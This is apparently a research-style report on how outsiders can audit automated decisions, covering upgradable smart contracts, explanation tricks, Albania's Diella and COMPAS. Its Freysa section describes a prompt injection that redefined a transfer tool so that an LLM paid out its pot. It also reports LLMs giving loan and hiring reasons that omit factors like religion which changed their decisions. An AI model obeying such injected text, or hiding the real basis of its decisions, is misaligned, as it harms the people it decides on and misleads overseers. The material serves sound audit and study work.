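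An outsider can usually find out who can upgrade the contract. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) includes a checklist for bridges, the contracts that move assets between blockchains, and much of it would work for the grant contract. The auditor first looks up the owner or administrator's address, which many proxies keep in a standard storage slot. If a single key controls that address, its holder can change the rule immediately. If the address belongs to another contract, that contract's code might require a vote or signatures from, say, three of five keys. A function often called `getMinDelay()` returns any compulsory waiting period.

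An upgrade also leaves a dated record, unlike the unannounced change in Claude's answers. Anyone can find the block in which the stored address changed and compare the old and new logic. But people who rely on explorers, the websites that display blockchain data, may not see the upgrade. Wang, He and colleagues found that the two main explorers failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts. In 319 cases, Etherscan displayed the wrong logic contract because the proxy kept one address in the slot that Etherscan reads and the real one elsewhere. Such a proxy can mislead users, though one of them contains a comment giving a more innocent purpose, to let Etherscan pick up the list of functions.

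The person who uses an upgrade key may not be its rightful holder. Wang, He and colleagues studied 37 security incidents that involved upgrades. In 14 of them, someone installed malicious code, usually after stealing a key.

### Facts from outside the blockchain

If no one can upgrade the grant contract, its rule is fixed and public, but the contract cannot look up anyone's income by itself. It needs an *oracle*, a service that brings outside data onto the blockchain. An oracle can guarantee that the figure 1,450 came from the tax office's website, as Allen and colleagues explain, but not that the figure is correct.

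Oracles also have keys. Anyone who steals the key used to sign the income reports can submit false incomes, and the contract will apply its test correctly to them.

Some inputs have to be judged rather than looked up. If a father's son stays with him at weekends, someone or something must decide whether the contract receives "child: yes" or "child: no". The code shows what follows from "yes", but not whether a caseworker, an LLM or a keyword script chose it.

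### A contract that pays on a signature

The office could also leave the whole decision outside the contract:

```
contract Grant {
    address constant K = 0x...;   // the account that key K controls

    constructor() payable {}      // the office deposits the grant money

    function pay(address payable applicant) public {
        require(msg.sender == K);
        applicant.transfer(0.2 ether);
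    }
}
```

`msg.sender` is the account that called the function. This contract has no income limit and doesn't mention children or rent. It pays 0.2 ether to any address if the request comes from K's account, and only someone with the private key K can sign a transaction from that account.

Three different offices could use this contract:

- A clerk reads each application and clicks "approve" in a wallet program, which signs with K.
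- A server runs the four-line script from the start of this report and signs with K whenever the result is "pay".
- An LLM reads the applicant's letter and calls a tool that signs with K.

All three send the same transaction, with the same function, the same applicant and a valid signature. Common wallet software calculates signatures deterministically, so if the fee and other details are also the same, the three signatures are identical. No analysis of the transaction can reveal which office sent it. An office could replace its clerk with an LLM by copying K to another computer, and the blockchain would not record the change.

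Patterns over many payments give weak hints about who or what decides. Payments at three every morning suggest automation, but either a script or an LLM could be making them. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, which is too coarse an interval to tell an LLM from a person by response time.

Even the record of decisions is incomplete, because the office can refuse an applicant by not signing. The blockchain then shows who was paid but not who was turned down, so an auditor can't compare the two groups. The first version of the contract would at least record a failed application if someone submitted it.

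### Why an LLM does not run inside the contract

The office might claim that its LLM *is* the smart contract, and arithmetic is enough to refute this on Ethereum. Every computer that checks the blockchain repeats every calculation, so users pay for each step in a unit called *gas*. A multiplication costs 5 gas and an addition costs 3. To process one token, or word fragment, a standard LLM does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters. For a model with ten billion parameters, that comes to:

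10,000,000,000 × 8 gas = 80 billion gas per token

Ethereum's gas limit for an entire block rose from 45 million to 60 million in November 2025, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*, and the Ethereum Foundation (2026) still gave 60 million in February 2026. Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, is meant to make room for more computation, but it had no launch date for the main network by late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

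At 60 million gas per block, processing one token would fill 1,333 blocks, or almost four and a half hours of Ethereum's entire capacity. A 20-token verdict would take nearly four days. The model would first have to read the application, which would take about three months for a 500-token letter. Packing several small numbers into one multiplication could reduce the computation, but even a tenfold reduction would leave 133 blocks per token. The estimate excludes the gas needed to fetch the parameters from storage.

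Much smaller models do fit. A single transaction may use at most 2^24 gas, about 16.8 million, which pays for some two million multiply-and-add steps. The logistic classifier from the start of this report needs only a few. Ethereum works in whole numbers, so the office would multiply the formula by 1,000 and pay if

12,000 − 10 × income + 3,000 × (1 if there is a child, otherwise 0) + 4 × rent

is above zero. Our applicant scores 380 and gets her grant. So a smart contract can contain a machine-learning model, and anyone could read this one's weights, though the code would not show where they came from.

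### What the blockchain showed about Freysa

Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, illustrates how much of an "AI-run" project outsiders can check. Players paid to send messages to an LLM that had instructions never to release a pot of money, and anyone who persuaded it to release the money would win it. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts before one succeeded.

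The LLM could call two tools, `approveTransfer` and `rejectTransfer`. The winning message, which Willison reproduces in *0xfreysa/agent*, redefined `approveTransfer` as the tool for *incoming* money and then offered to contribute $100. The LLM called `approveTransfer`, and the winner received the whole pot of 13.19 ether.

Anyone could check how the contract handled money. Its code was public, and 70% of each fee went into the pot, according to The Decoder. Reports of the fees conflict. Willison gives the highest fee as $444.36, while The Decoder puts it at $4,500 and the average at $418.93. At that average, 482 messages would have added about $141,000 to the pot, three times what the winner received, so at least one of The Decoder's figures must be wrong. Anyone can check both accounts by adding up the payments in the public records.

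Players largely had to trust the makers about the AI. The makers had published Freysa's prompt and source code, which Willison counts in the game's favour, but the LLM ran in an ordinary application outside the contract. No one could check that application against the published code in the way verification services check contracts. The record of the winning conversation also came from the makers, since Willison found it in the website's source code.

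The conversation is good evidence of an LLM, since neither a plain script nor a person guarding $47,000 would be likely to fall for the new definition of `approveTransfer`. But if the makers had written the replies themselves and approved the payment by hand, the blockchain would have shown the same transfer. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they did, but Allen and colleagues note that organisations are quite often suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run. Special hardware or a cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced an output.

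### AI agents with their own accounts

Since Freysa, developers have enabled many LLM agents to trade, pay and vote on blockchains. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) compares 20 systems already in use. Such agents often need access to their users' private keys, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security. When an agent signs with its user's key, outsiders can't tell its transactions from the user's. An agent with a separate account is easier to track, but anyone with a copy of its key can sign transactions as the agent.

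*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a standard key is poorly suited to an agent because whoever holds it fully controls the account. It recommends delegating limited powers instead, with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients, emergency revocation, and human approval for transactions above a certain amount. A *smart account*, a contract that serves as an account, can enforce many of these limits.

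The grant contract could, for instance, allow K to make ten payments a day and require a second key, H, for any more. Outsiders could read both conditions in the code, and the conditions would apply equally whether a clerk, a script or an LLM was using K. The cap would limit the damage from bad decisions even if nobody outside the office knew what was making them.

It is harder to confirm that H provides human approval. The office may say that a supervisor holds H, but the blockchain shows only that both keys signed, and both could be on the same server as the LLM. Even if a supervisor does hold H, they may approve payments without looking at them, much as Revenue NSW's reviewer did.

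## What does an operator's explanation of a decision prove?

Few grant applicants will read bytecode or send an office thousands of test applications. Those who are refused get a letter giving a reason, and in some places they have a legal right to that reason. Many people hope such explanations will reveal how an opaque system makes decisions, including whether it uses facts it shouldn't, such as nationality or age. An explanation can help with this, but mostly when somebody compares it with the decisions other applicants received.

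### Three ways to explain a refusal

Suppose the office uses the logistic classifier, which scores childless applicants at 12 − 0.01 × income + 0.004 × rent and pays if the score is above zero. A childless applicant with an income of 1,500 and a rent of 700 scores −0.2, so the office refuses her. Its letter could contain:

- a reason: "Your income is too high for a childless applicant with your rent."
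- the weights of the factors: "Income −2.0, rent +0.4."
- a counterfactual: "We would have paid you if your income had been 1,479."

All three are correct, but the weights depend on a choice the applicant can't see. SHAP, a popular method for calculating them, compares the applicant with a reference group. For a simple formula like this one, it multiplies each number in the formula by the gap between the applicant's figure and the group's average. The weights above come from a group of childless applicants with an average income of 1,300 and an average rent of 600. If the group averages are 1,500 and 900 instead, income contributes 0 and rent contributes −0.8, which makes her rent seem to be the problem even though the classifier and the decision are the same.

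Outsiders who calculate weights themselves usually have to use a surrogate model, which adds another source of error. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) revisits an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news outlet The Markup. Different surrogates of the same system produced SHAP weights that contradicted each other.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes the practical standard that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do in similar cases. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, set a stricter standard, under which an honest reason must hold for everyone in the same position. If the office refuses someone because he has no child and his rent is 800 or less, it must also refuse every other childless applicant whose rent is 800 or less.

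### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan compare the operator to a bouncer at a club. Suppose the bouncer turns a man away because of his skin colour but blames his white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes and didn't get in, so everything he can check fits the explanation. To catch the lie, he would have to see what happens to other people in white shoes.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) separates three easily confused questions about an explanation: whether it fits the input, whether it supports the decision, and whether it caused the decision. An outside observer can answer only the first two.

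A program can produce such explanations automatically. Suppose the grant office has stopped publishing its policy and secretly demands a higher rent from foreign nationals:

```
if income >= 1500:       refuse()
elif has_child:          pay()
elif foreign_national:   pay() if rent > 800 else refuse()
else:                    pay() if rent > 700 else refuse()
```

Before writing a letter, the program copies this decision tree, deletes the test for nationality, and keeps only the branch that the applicant followed. The remaining policy for a foreign national is "income below 1,500, and either a child or a rent above 800"; for a citizen, the 800 is replaced by 700. Neither version mentions nationality, and each gives the correct decision for the person who receives it. Le Merrer and Trédan call this a *public relations attack*, and their algorithm for decision trees works similarly.

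Suppose an office refuses a foreign national who has an income of 1,450, no child and a rent of 720. It writes that he has no child and that his rent is not above 800. Both statements are true, and the office did apply a limit of 800 to him. It could truthfully add that it would have paid him at a rent of 801, and a second application could confirm this. The letter is misleading because it implies that the limit is 800 for everyone.

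Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can rule out this trick from a single explanation. Every rule that uses only permitted facts has an opposite, which refuses everyone the rule pays and pays everyone it refuses. Exactly one of the two refuses this applicant, so half of all possible rules that ignore nationality are consistent with his refusal, and the office can pick any of them to explain it. Most would be absurd as policies, but the tree above shows how easily an office can find a plausible one.

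### Two neighbours compare their letters

The refused man's next-door neighbour is a citizen. She has the same income and rent as he does, and no child either:

| | Citizen | Foreign national |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Child | no | no |
| Rent | 720 | 720 |
| Decision | pay | refuse |
| Reason given | rent above 700 | rent not above 800 |

Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people, who are alike in every permitted respect but whom the system treats differently, an *incoherent pair*. A rule that uses only income, children and rent must give both neighbours the same answer, so it cannot have produced both letters. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that if a forbidden fact ever changes a decision, at least one incoherent pair exists among the possible applicants.

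The proof assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same input, and that the observer knows every permitted fact. Neither is certain in a real office. The office may have raised the limit from 700 to 800 between the two letters, or considered the neighbours' savings without mentioning them. An LLM that samples its words may also decide identical cases differently. One incoherent pair is good evidence that the letters leave something out, but more pairs are needed to show that the missing factor is nationality.

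A neighbour's case can contradict the office's explanation without matching the applicant's exactly. The refusal letter implies that nobody without a child gets a grant at a rent of 800 or less, so one childless person who got a grant at a rent of 750 contradicts it, whatever their income. A letter that cites only "our eligibility criteria" would be much harder to contradict. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, told lenders that their reasons for refusing credit must be specific and accurate, according to ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023).

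### How many pairs does it take?

Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard incoherent pairs are to find. They used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each one a good or bad credit risk. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict the label, with an average accuracy of 77%. Then they took 50 customers and replaced each one's sensitive features with those of the other 49, leaving everything else alone. This is how often the network's verdict changed, on average:

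| Features swapped | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% |
| Age | 1.40% |
| Employment | 1.86% |
| Foreign worker or not | 2.27% |
| All four | 4.25% |

Each change is an incoherent pair. If a share p of all pairs is incoherent, the chance that n random pairs reveal nothing is (1 − p)^n. To bring that chance down to 1%, a tester needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 4.25%, the formula gives 107 pairs at 99% confidence. Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 at that level, but the formula gives 160 for 99.9%. For sex and marital status alone, they report 2,555 pairs, while the formula gives 1,704.

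They conclude that one person acting alone has little hope of detecting the trick. That is reasonable for someone who applies once, but a regulator or newspaper could easily send 107 pairs of applications if the office's form accepts invented people.

The networks in this experiment also discriminated fairly mildly. Nobody had designed them to discriminate, and they used the sensitive features only as far as this helped in training. An office that discriminates more heavily is easier to catch. Suppose it would pay 60% of applicants as citizens but only 15% of the same applicants as foreign nationals, and being foreign never helps an applicant. Then 45% of pairs are incoherent, and eight pairs are enough to catch it with 99% confidence.

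A system may recognise testers and treat them differently from everyone else, which weakens every outside test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) assumes this in its worst case.

### Explanations that real users received

Facebook has offered a "Why am I seeing this?" button on its advertisements since 2014. To test the button's explanations, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, bought advertisements and aimed them at volunteers whose browsers recorded the explanations. They could then compare each explanation with the targeting criteria they had chosen. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

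Researchers set two or three targeting criteria in 79 of the campaigns, but Facebook's explanations never showed more than one. When the criteria were of the same type, Facebook always showed the one shared by the most users. If the researchers targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), Facebook mentioned only video games. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that nearly everyone meets, such as using Facebook on a phone. Facebook responded that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews their ads, according to Quartz's *"Why am I seeing this ad" explanations on Facebook are incomplete*.

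The explanations also suggested criteria that nobody had set. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet every explanation added that the researchers might want to reach people in the volunteer's location. Andreou and colleagues doubt that Facebook meant to mislead anyone.

When the criteria were of different types, Facebook seemed to follow a fixed order, with demographic facts first and behaviour last. The researchers had therefore worked out a good part of the rule for writing explanations, but they had learned much less about how Facebook chooses advertisements, which also depends on an auction between advertisers and on Facebook's own matching algorithm. The program that explains a decision may be separate from the one that makes it, so even a thorough study of the explanations may reveal only how the explaining program works.

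Facebook's owner, Meta, has since encouraged advertisers to let its AI pick the audience. In early 2024, Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 advertisements and Meta's explanations for showing them from 201 people. For 67% of the advertisements for local services, such as property listings or events in a particular town, Meta gave only generic reasons, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. These reasons don't explain why someone in Ohio sees houses in Ohio. Castleman and Korolova suspect that the AI chose the audience and that Meta's explanations were generic because they were designed to show criteria that advertisers pick from a list. They couldn't confirm this because Meta doesn't disclose which advertisements use the AI.

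Some explanations are false in ways that a user can detect alone. For *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024), Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou used automated accounts to collect TikTok's reasons for recommending videos. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the account's recommendations. Le Merrer and Trédan had assumed that even a dishonest operator would avoid reasons that the user knows to be false.

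### When an LLM explains its own decision

If the grant office uses an LLM to make the decision, it can prompt the model to explain it and paste the output into the letter. That explanation can be misleading even if no one at the office intends it to be.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs, mostly from 2025, decide on job candidates, loans and university admissions. Each application had two versions that were meant to differ in only one respect. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received the same loan application with different sentences about the applicant's religion. It rejected one version and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was that the debt was too high for the income, and its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason.

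A single pair like this could differ by chance, since an LLM's answers vary. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore ran up to 2,500 pairs and counted the changes in each direction, which should roughly cancel out if they are random. Claude approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more approvals in 2,500 pairs, which is far too many to be chance. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

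All seven models were influenced by at least one factor that they rarely cited, although the effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and conceal that it was doing so, and they detected 34 of the 40 biases they had planted. However, an LLM wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than intended, and the method can find only factors that an LLM proposed for testing.

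Other studies are more favourable to LLMs' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that these explanations help observers predict what a model will do. For *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models which changes to a text would have reversed their decision, then made those changes and asked for a new decision. With each doubling of a model's size, the share of changes that reversed the decision rose by about 12 percentage points. *Position* (2026) suggests training models on this kind of check, so that the reasons they give match their behaviour on altered cases.

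These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation based on debt and income can predict most loan decisions correctly and still omit a factor that changes the outcome of a few in a hundred. A counterfactual can also be true and leave out the important part, as when the grant office tells the foreign national that it would have paid him if his rent had been 801.

### Collecting explanations from many people

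The two neighbours found their incoherent pair by luck. Tenants' associations, newspapers or lawyers could search for such pairs systematically by collecting letters from hundreds of applicants. Le Merrer and Trédan recommend this kind of pooling and mention a study that used 43 Uber accounts to investigate surge pricing. They also warn about privacy, since grant letters contain incomes and family details. The people who send letters may not be typical, either. If only refused applicants send them, the collection will include no one who got a grant, and therefore no incoherent pairs.

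A regulator can avoid this problem by demanding the office's records of all decisions and searching them for pairs of real applicants. It can also compare whole groups. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) covers examinations of lenders that use credit-scoring models. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), the examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants for credit cards had worse outcomes than white applicants, which no single refusal letter could have shown. But a gap between groups isn't an incoherent pair, because the groups may also differ in income or debts. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the CFPB also called on lenders to test rigorously whether their stated reasons for refusals are right.

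Old letters are worth keeping too. If the foreign national applies again with the same figures and the office gives him a different reason, it has either changed its rule or made up at least one of the reasons. Explanations sometimes change innocently. Andreou and colleagues found that 3% of the advertisements that a volunteer saw more than once had different explanations, and in over half of these cases only the location changed, perhaps because the volunteer had travelled. Systems also change so often that a single audit soon goes out of date, so KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* recommends continuous audits over long periods.

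The grant office's trick works because the office can invent a new policy for every letter. A cryptographic proof can prevent this by tying all the explanations to one hidden model. *ExpProof* (2025) describes such a proof but warns that an operator could still train the model itself to produce innocuous explanations for biased decisions.

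## How does a vague description limit outside scrutiny?

An auditor needs a claim to test, which at the grant office could be a published income limit, a named model or the reason given in a refusal letter. If the operator says only that "AI" makes the decisions, the auditor has no such claim to test, and almost any finding is consistent with the operator's description. A well-known recent example is Diella, Albania's "AI minister".

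### What Albania announced

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an animated woman in traditional dress, as a member of his new government. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), Diella would manage and award all public contracts and remove people from the bidding process, and tenders would become "100% free of corruption". Albania wants to join the EU, and rigged contracts are one of the main obstacles.

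The legal texts are much more modest. In the translation by AI World, Article 2 of the president's decree of 12 September gives Rama "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. DW reported that Diella was not on the cabinet list the president approved three days later. According to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025), the president stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether the arrangement violated the constitution. The Albanian Government's page about the swearing-in lists Rama as responsible for a virtual *ministry*, not a minister. These provisions make Rama responsible for the virtual minister or ministry, but they don't describe how it would handle a tender.

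The avatar's purpose had been to replace people, but a week later, on 18 September, the government played a three-minute speech in parliament in which the avatar said, "I am not here to replace people but to help them" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

Diella demonstrably helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. Semini put its work there at about a million inquiries and documents by September 2025. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) gives figures of over three million interactions and 160,000 documents by November 2026, when version 4.0 could converse in natural language. This work is useful, but it doesn't show what part, if any, Diella plays in tenders, just as a chat with the grant office's adviser doesn't show who decides the grant.

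Outsiders have had to guess which model Diella uses. An analysis by the EU's foreign-policy institute, EUISS (2025), found signs that it used OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, but no official document that confirmed this. The analysis also reports that the government repeatedly promised human supervision, with elected officials formally making the decisions. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) notes that sceptics had heard no details of that supervision or of safeguards against manipulation. The announcement also didn't include any scoring criteria.

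### A year later

Public Finance's *Machinery of government* (January 2026) reported that responsibilities for procurement had been moving gradually to Diella since September. In the article, Thomas Erwin of the consultancy EY described Diella as "a decision support system for humans". Later statements by Albanian officials make the gradual transfer hard to believe.

In March Rama set 2027 as the target for AI-based procurement, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). By May he reported that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had cleared them, and that construction of the system was about to start, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. In September the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development". The network concluded that Diella's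 role in tenders remained unclear, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

On 17 November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni. The public broadcaster's headline, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026), calls it a "virtual assistant". Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* calls it an AI system that will focus on "a range of procurement processes". According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, Rama said at the same event that AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, that Diella would hold a virtual file on each business, and that work on the new procurement system was beginning.

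As of late 2026, Diella most likely does not score tenders. Fourteen months of coverage presented a portal assistant and a specification as an AI that awards contracts. The announcement was too vague for anyone to catch this quickly. If Rama had said "from 1 January, this program will score every road tender", one losing bidder could have shown in January that the claim was false.

Rama's description improved in one respect in November, when he promised that anyone with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it manually, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". Outsiders can hold him to that promise once there is a process to check.

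### One tender, three kinds of scoring

Suppose the system does get built, and it scores road tenders out of 100. Price earns up to 60 points, calculated as 60 × lowest price / the bidder's price. Quality earns up to 40. Two invented companies bid:

| | Price | Price points | Quality points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 million | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| South | 12 million | 50 | 36 | 86 |

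South wins by one point, and the road costs two million more. North can check the price points with a calculator. The rest depends on where the 36 came from, and "the AI scored it" could mean at least three things.

The system could be a checklist that gives six points for each of six certificates. In that case, North should ask who wrote the list and whether South was the only company in the country that held all six. Tailoring the criteria to a favoured bidder is an old way to rig a tender, and software that applies those criteria correctly will award the contract to that bidder every time.

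Diella could be a classifier trained on past awards. In that case, the checklist questions would be useless, and North would need to know which awards were used. A classifier trained on rigged awards would reproduce the riggers' preferences without anyone paying a bribe. This is a real concern in Albania, where prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The case is still open, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders.

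An LLM may instead have read both bids and produced the number. In that case, North should ask for the model's name and version, its instructions and its sampling settings, and have somebody score the same documents again. If South gets 34 on the second run, its total drops to 84 and North wins. An auditor should also search South's bid for a prompt injection, perhaps in white text on a white page.

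| | Checklist | Classifier | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents to request | criteria, code, record of changes | training data, inputs, error rates | model version, instructions, settings, logs |
| Useful test | recalculate by hand | compare similar bids from different kinds of company | repeat the scoring, reword the bid, look for planted text |
| Whom to question first | the official who approved the criteria | whoever chose the past awards | whoever wrote the instructions |

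A bidder who doesn't know which column applies will probably pick the wrong one. If the system is a checklist, the office can truthfully answer a request for "the training data" by saying that none exists. A request for "the algorithm" may fail if the office has only a subscription to an LLM and a page of instructions. Scoring a bid a hundred times is a good way to test an LLM, but it wastes time if the system is a checklist. Many freedom-of-information requests take weeks or months, and deadlines for challenging a tender are usually short, so one wrong guess can lose the bidder the chance to challenge.

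The last row matters most to someone who wants a remedy. Under the decree, Rama answers for Diella's "establishment and functioning", but El País reports that the government never designated a particular person as legally responsible for its decisions. Both can be true, because a prime minister can be responsible for a system's existence without being the person who must explain South's 36 points. Tirana Times quoted a Facebook user who predicted, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

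Kayser-Bril extends this argument to corruption. Officials and companies that collude over a tender risk exposure, but he points out that they could avoid much of that risk by letting a black box pick the winner after someone has altered its code or fed it doctored training data. He is speculating about a system that doesn't exist yet, and he doesn't accuse Rama of planning to rig it. Still, the two manipulations leave traces in different places, so an investigator would have to know the kind of system to know where to look.

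Nobody can see inside a human official's mind, so Sheena Thompson of EY thinks people are oversensitive about software being a black box. But the public knows that a human official is human, and anti-corruption law relies on that knowledge. Investigators can look for conflicts of interest, such as a brother-in-law on South's board, or for unexplained wealth, such as a villa. The equivalent questions for software depend on what kind of software it is.

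### Three sources of opacity, and a fourth

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguishes three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state conceals the workings to protect itself or its business.
- **Lack of expertise.** The code may be available, but most people can't read code.
- **The workings themselves.** A learned model may combine so many inputs in so many ways that even a specialist who has everything can't turn the result into a humanly meaningful reason.

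These three obstacles to scrutiny need different remedies. Disclosure only addresses secrecy. An expert adviser helps a bidder who has the code but can't read it. If a model is too complex even for experts to understand, the operator may have to use a simpler one, or auditors may have to rely on tests of its behaviour.

The word "AI" makes rule-based systems and smart contracts look like machine-learning models. People have heard that nobody understands neural networks, so they don't expect an explanation, and an operator with a four-line script can benefit from that. The missing facts about Diella include the name of the model, the weight of price against quality, and the official who signs. Each could be stated in a few words and has little to do with how hard neural networks are to understand.

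For much of Diella's first year, it seems nobody had decided how the system would work. This doesn't fit any of Burrell's three categories of opacity, because there were no workings for outsiders to see. When a description is vague, outsiders can't tell whether a system's workings are hidden or don't exist.

### Labels that claim too much

Companies have financial reasons to exaggerate their use of AI, and US authorities have treated some of the exaggerations as fraud. The US attorney's office in Manhattan said that Saniger, the founder of Nate, raised more than $40 million from investors for the shopping app, which allegedly relied on contractors. He also allegedly hid the real automation rate from most of his employees. If so, an investor could have questioned many of them and still believed the company's claims about its AI.

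The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, brought its first two "AI washing" cases in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed that its machine learning used clients' data, such as their spending and social media, to pick investments. The SEC found Delphia had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid $400,000 between them, without admitting or denying the findings.

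In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its product for taking spoken drive-through orders eliminated human order-taking. According to the SEC's order, the vast majority of orders needed human help, and for a time the product used another company's speech recognition. Customers heard a voice and got their food in either case, so they couldn't tell from the exchange whether a human had helped.

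The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, challenged a different sort of overclaim by DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The software was real, but the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

Most of these cases rest on a statement that was specific enough to be false. Nate told investors that software completed the purchases, Presto used the word "eliminates", and Delphia named the data it claimed to use. If the three had promised only "an AI-powered experience", the authorities would have had a much weaker case, since using a single spam filter might have made the claim true. A careful lawyer will therefore advise a company to be vague. The authorities could also demand internal records, which a customer or a losing bidder can't.

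Labels can also hide a model's involvement. The letters that ended the humanities grants carried an official's name rather than ChatGPT's, and a recipient who believes that a person read their file has no reason to ask for the prompt.

### COMPAS, a secret formula

COMPAS is a questionnaire and a set of scores that courts in several US states use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its vendor, Northpointe (now called Equivant), treats the full formula as a trade secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld Eric Loomis's prison sentence, although the judge had considered a COMPAS score and Loomis couldn't see how the vendor had calculated it.

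Critics often describe COMPAS as an opaque AI that weighs 137 answers. The vendor's own guide describes something much plainer. Its score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

This has the same form as the grant office's logistic score. The vendor kept the weights secret, but knowing the form was enough for Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) to test it in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had obtained for an earlier investigation.

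They reason that, at any given age, the lowest possible score belongs to someone with no violence, no noncompliance, no vocational problems, and no arrest before the current one. That person's current age is also their age at first arrest, so the formula reduces to a constant minus (w₁ + w₂) × age. The lowest scores, plotted against age, should therefore lie on a straight line, whatever the secret weights are. For example, if the lowest score falls by half a point between ages 20 and 30, it must also fall by half a point between 50 and 60.

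The lowest scores lay on a curve that dropped steeply among young adults and then flattened. So the published description appears to be wrong, or at least incomplete. Rudin and colleagues didn't have every input to the score, and they presented their account of the formula as a hypothesis.

ProPublica had concluded from the same records that the COMPAS scores were biased against Black defendants. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica modelled age wrongly, which made race seem to influence the score more than it did. Once they allowed for the curve in age, they found little sign that COMPAS used race except through age and criminal history, which differ between racial groups. They don't conclude that the scores are fair. They complain that secrecy led skilled people to argue for years about the wrong thing, while clerks' typing errors in defendants' records went unnoticed.

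The vendor disputes much of the criticism. In 2018 it answered another study by saying that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions concern a defendant's needs, such as treatment. Jackson and Mendoza, who worked for the company, replied to Rudin and colleagues in *Setting the Record Straight* (2020). They rejected the label "black box" and repeated that critics had confused the needs assessment with the risk scores. The vendor has a good point about the number of inputs, but it undermines the case for secrecy, because if the score is a short sum, the company could settle the dispute by publishing it.

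The vendor's guide may have been wrong, but it was specific enough for three academics to challenge it using a public dataset. The description "an AI-powered minister" is too vague for anyone to draw a graph that would contradict it.

### What governments hand over

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 public-records requests in 23 US states about six predictive programs, which local governments used for purposes such as policing, bail and child protection. They wanted to learn what policy choices the programs contained and how well they worked, but in almost every case the responses didn't tell them.

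Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies made overbroad claims of trade secrecy, but a bigger obstacle was that agencies often had no informative records to release. The vendor had made the design choices, and the agency had never asked for an account of them or written down its own aims. This resembles the empty box in Albania, and a stronger right to information doesn't solve it, because there are no documents to request. Brauneis and Goodman recommend that governments create these records and require contractors to explain how they developed the program. They think outsiders can usually do without the source code.

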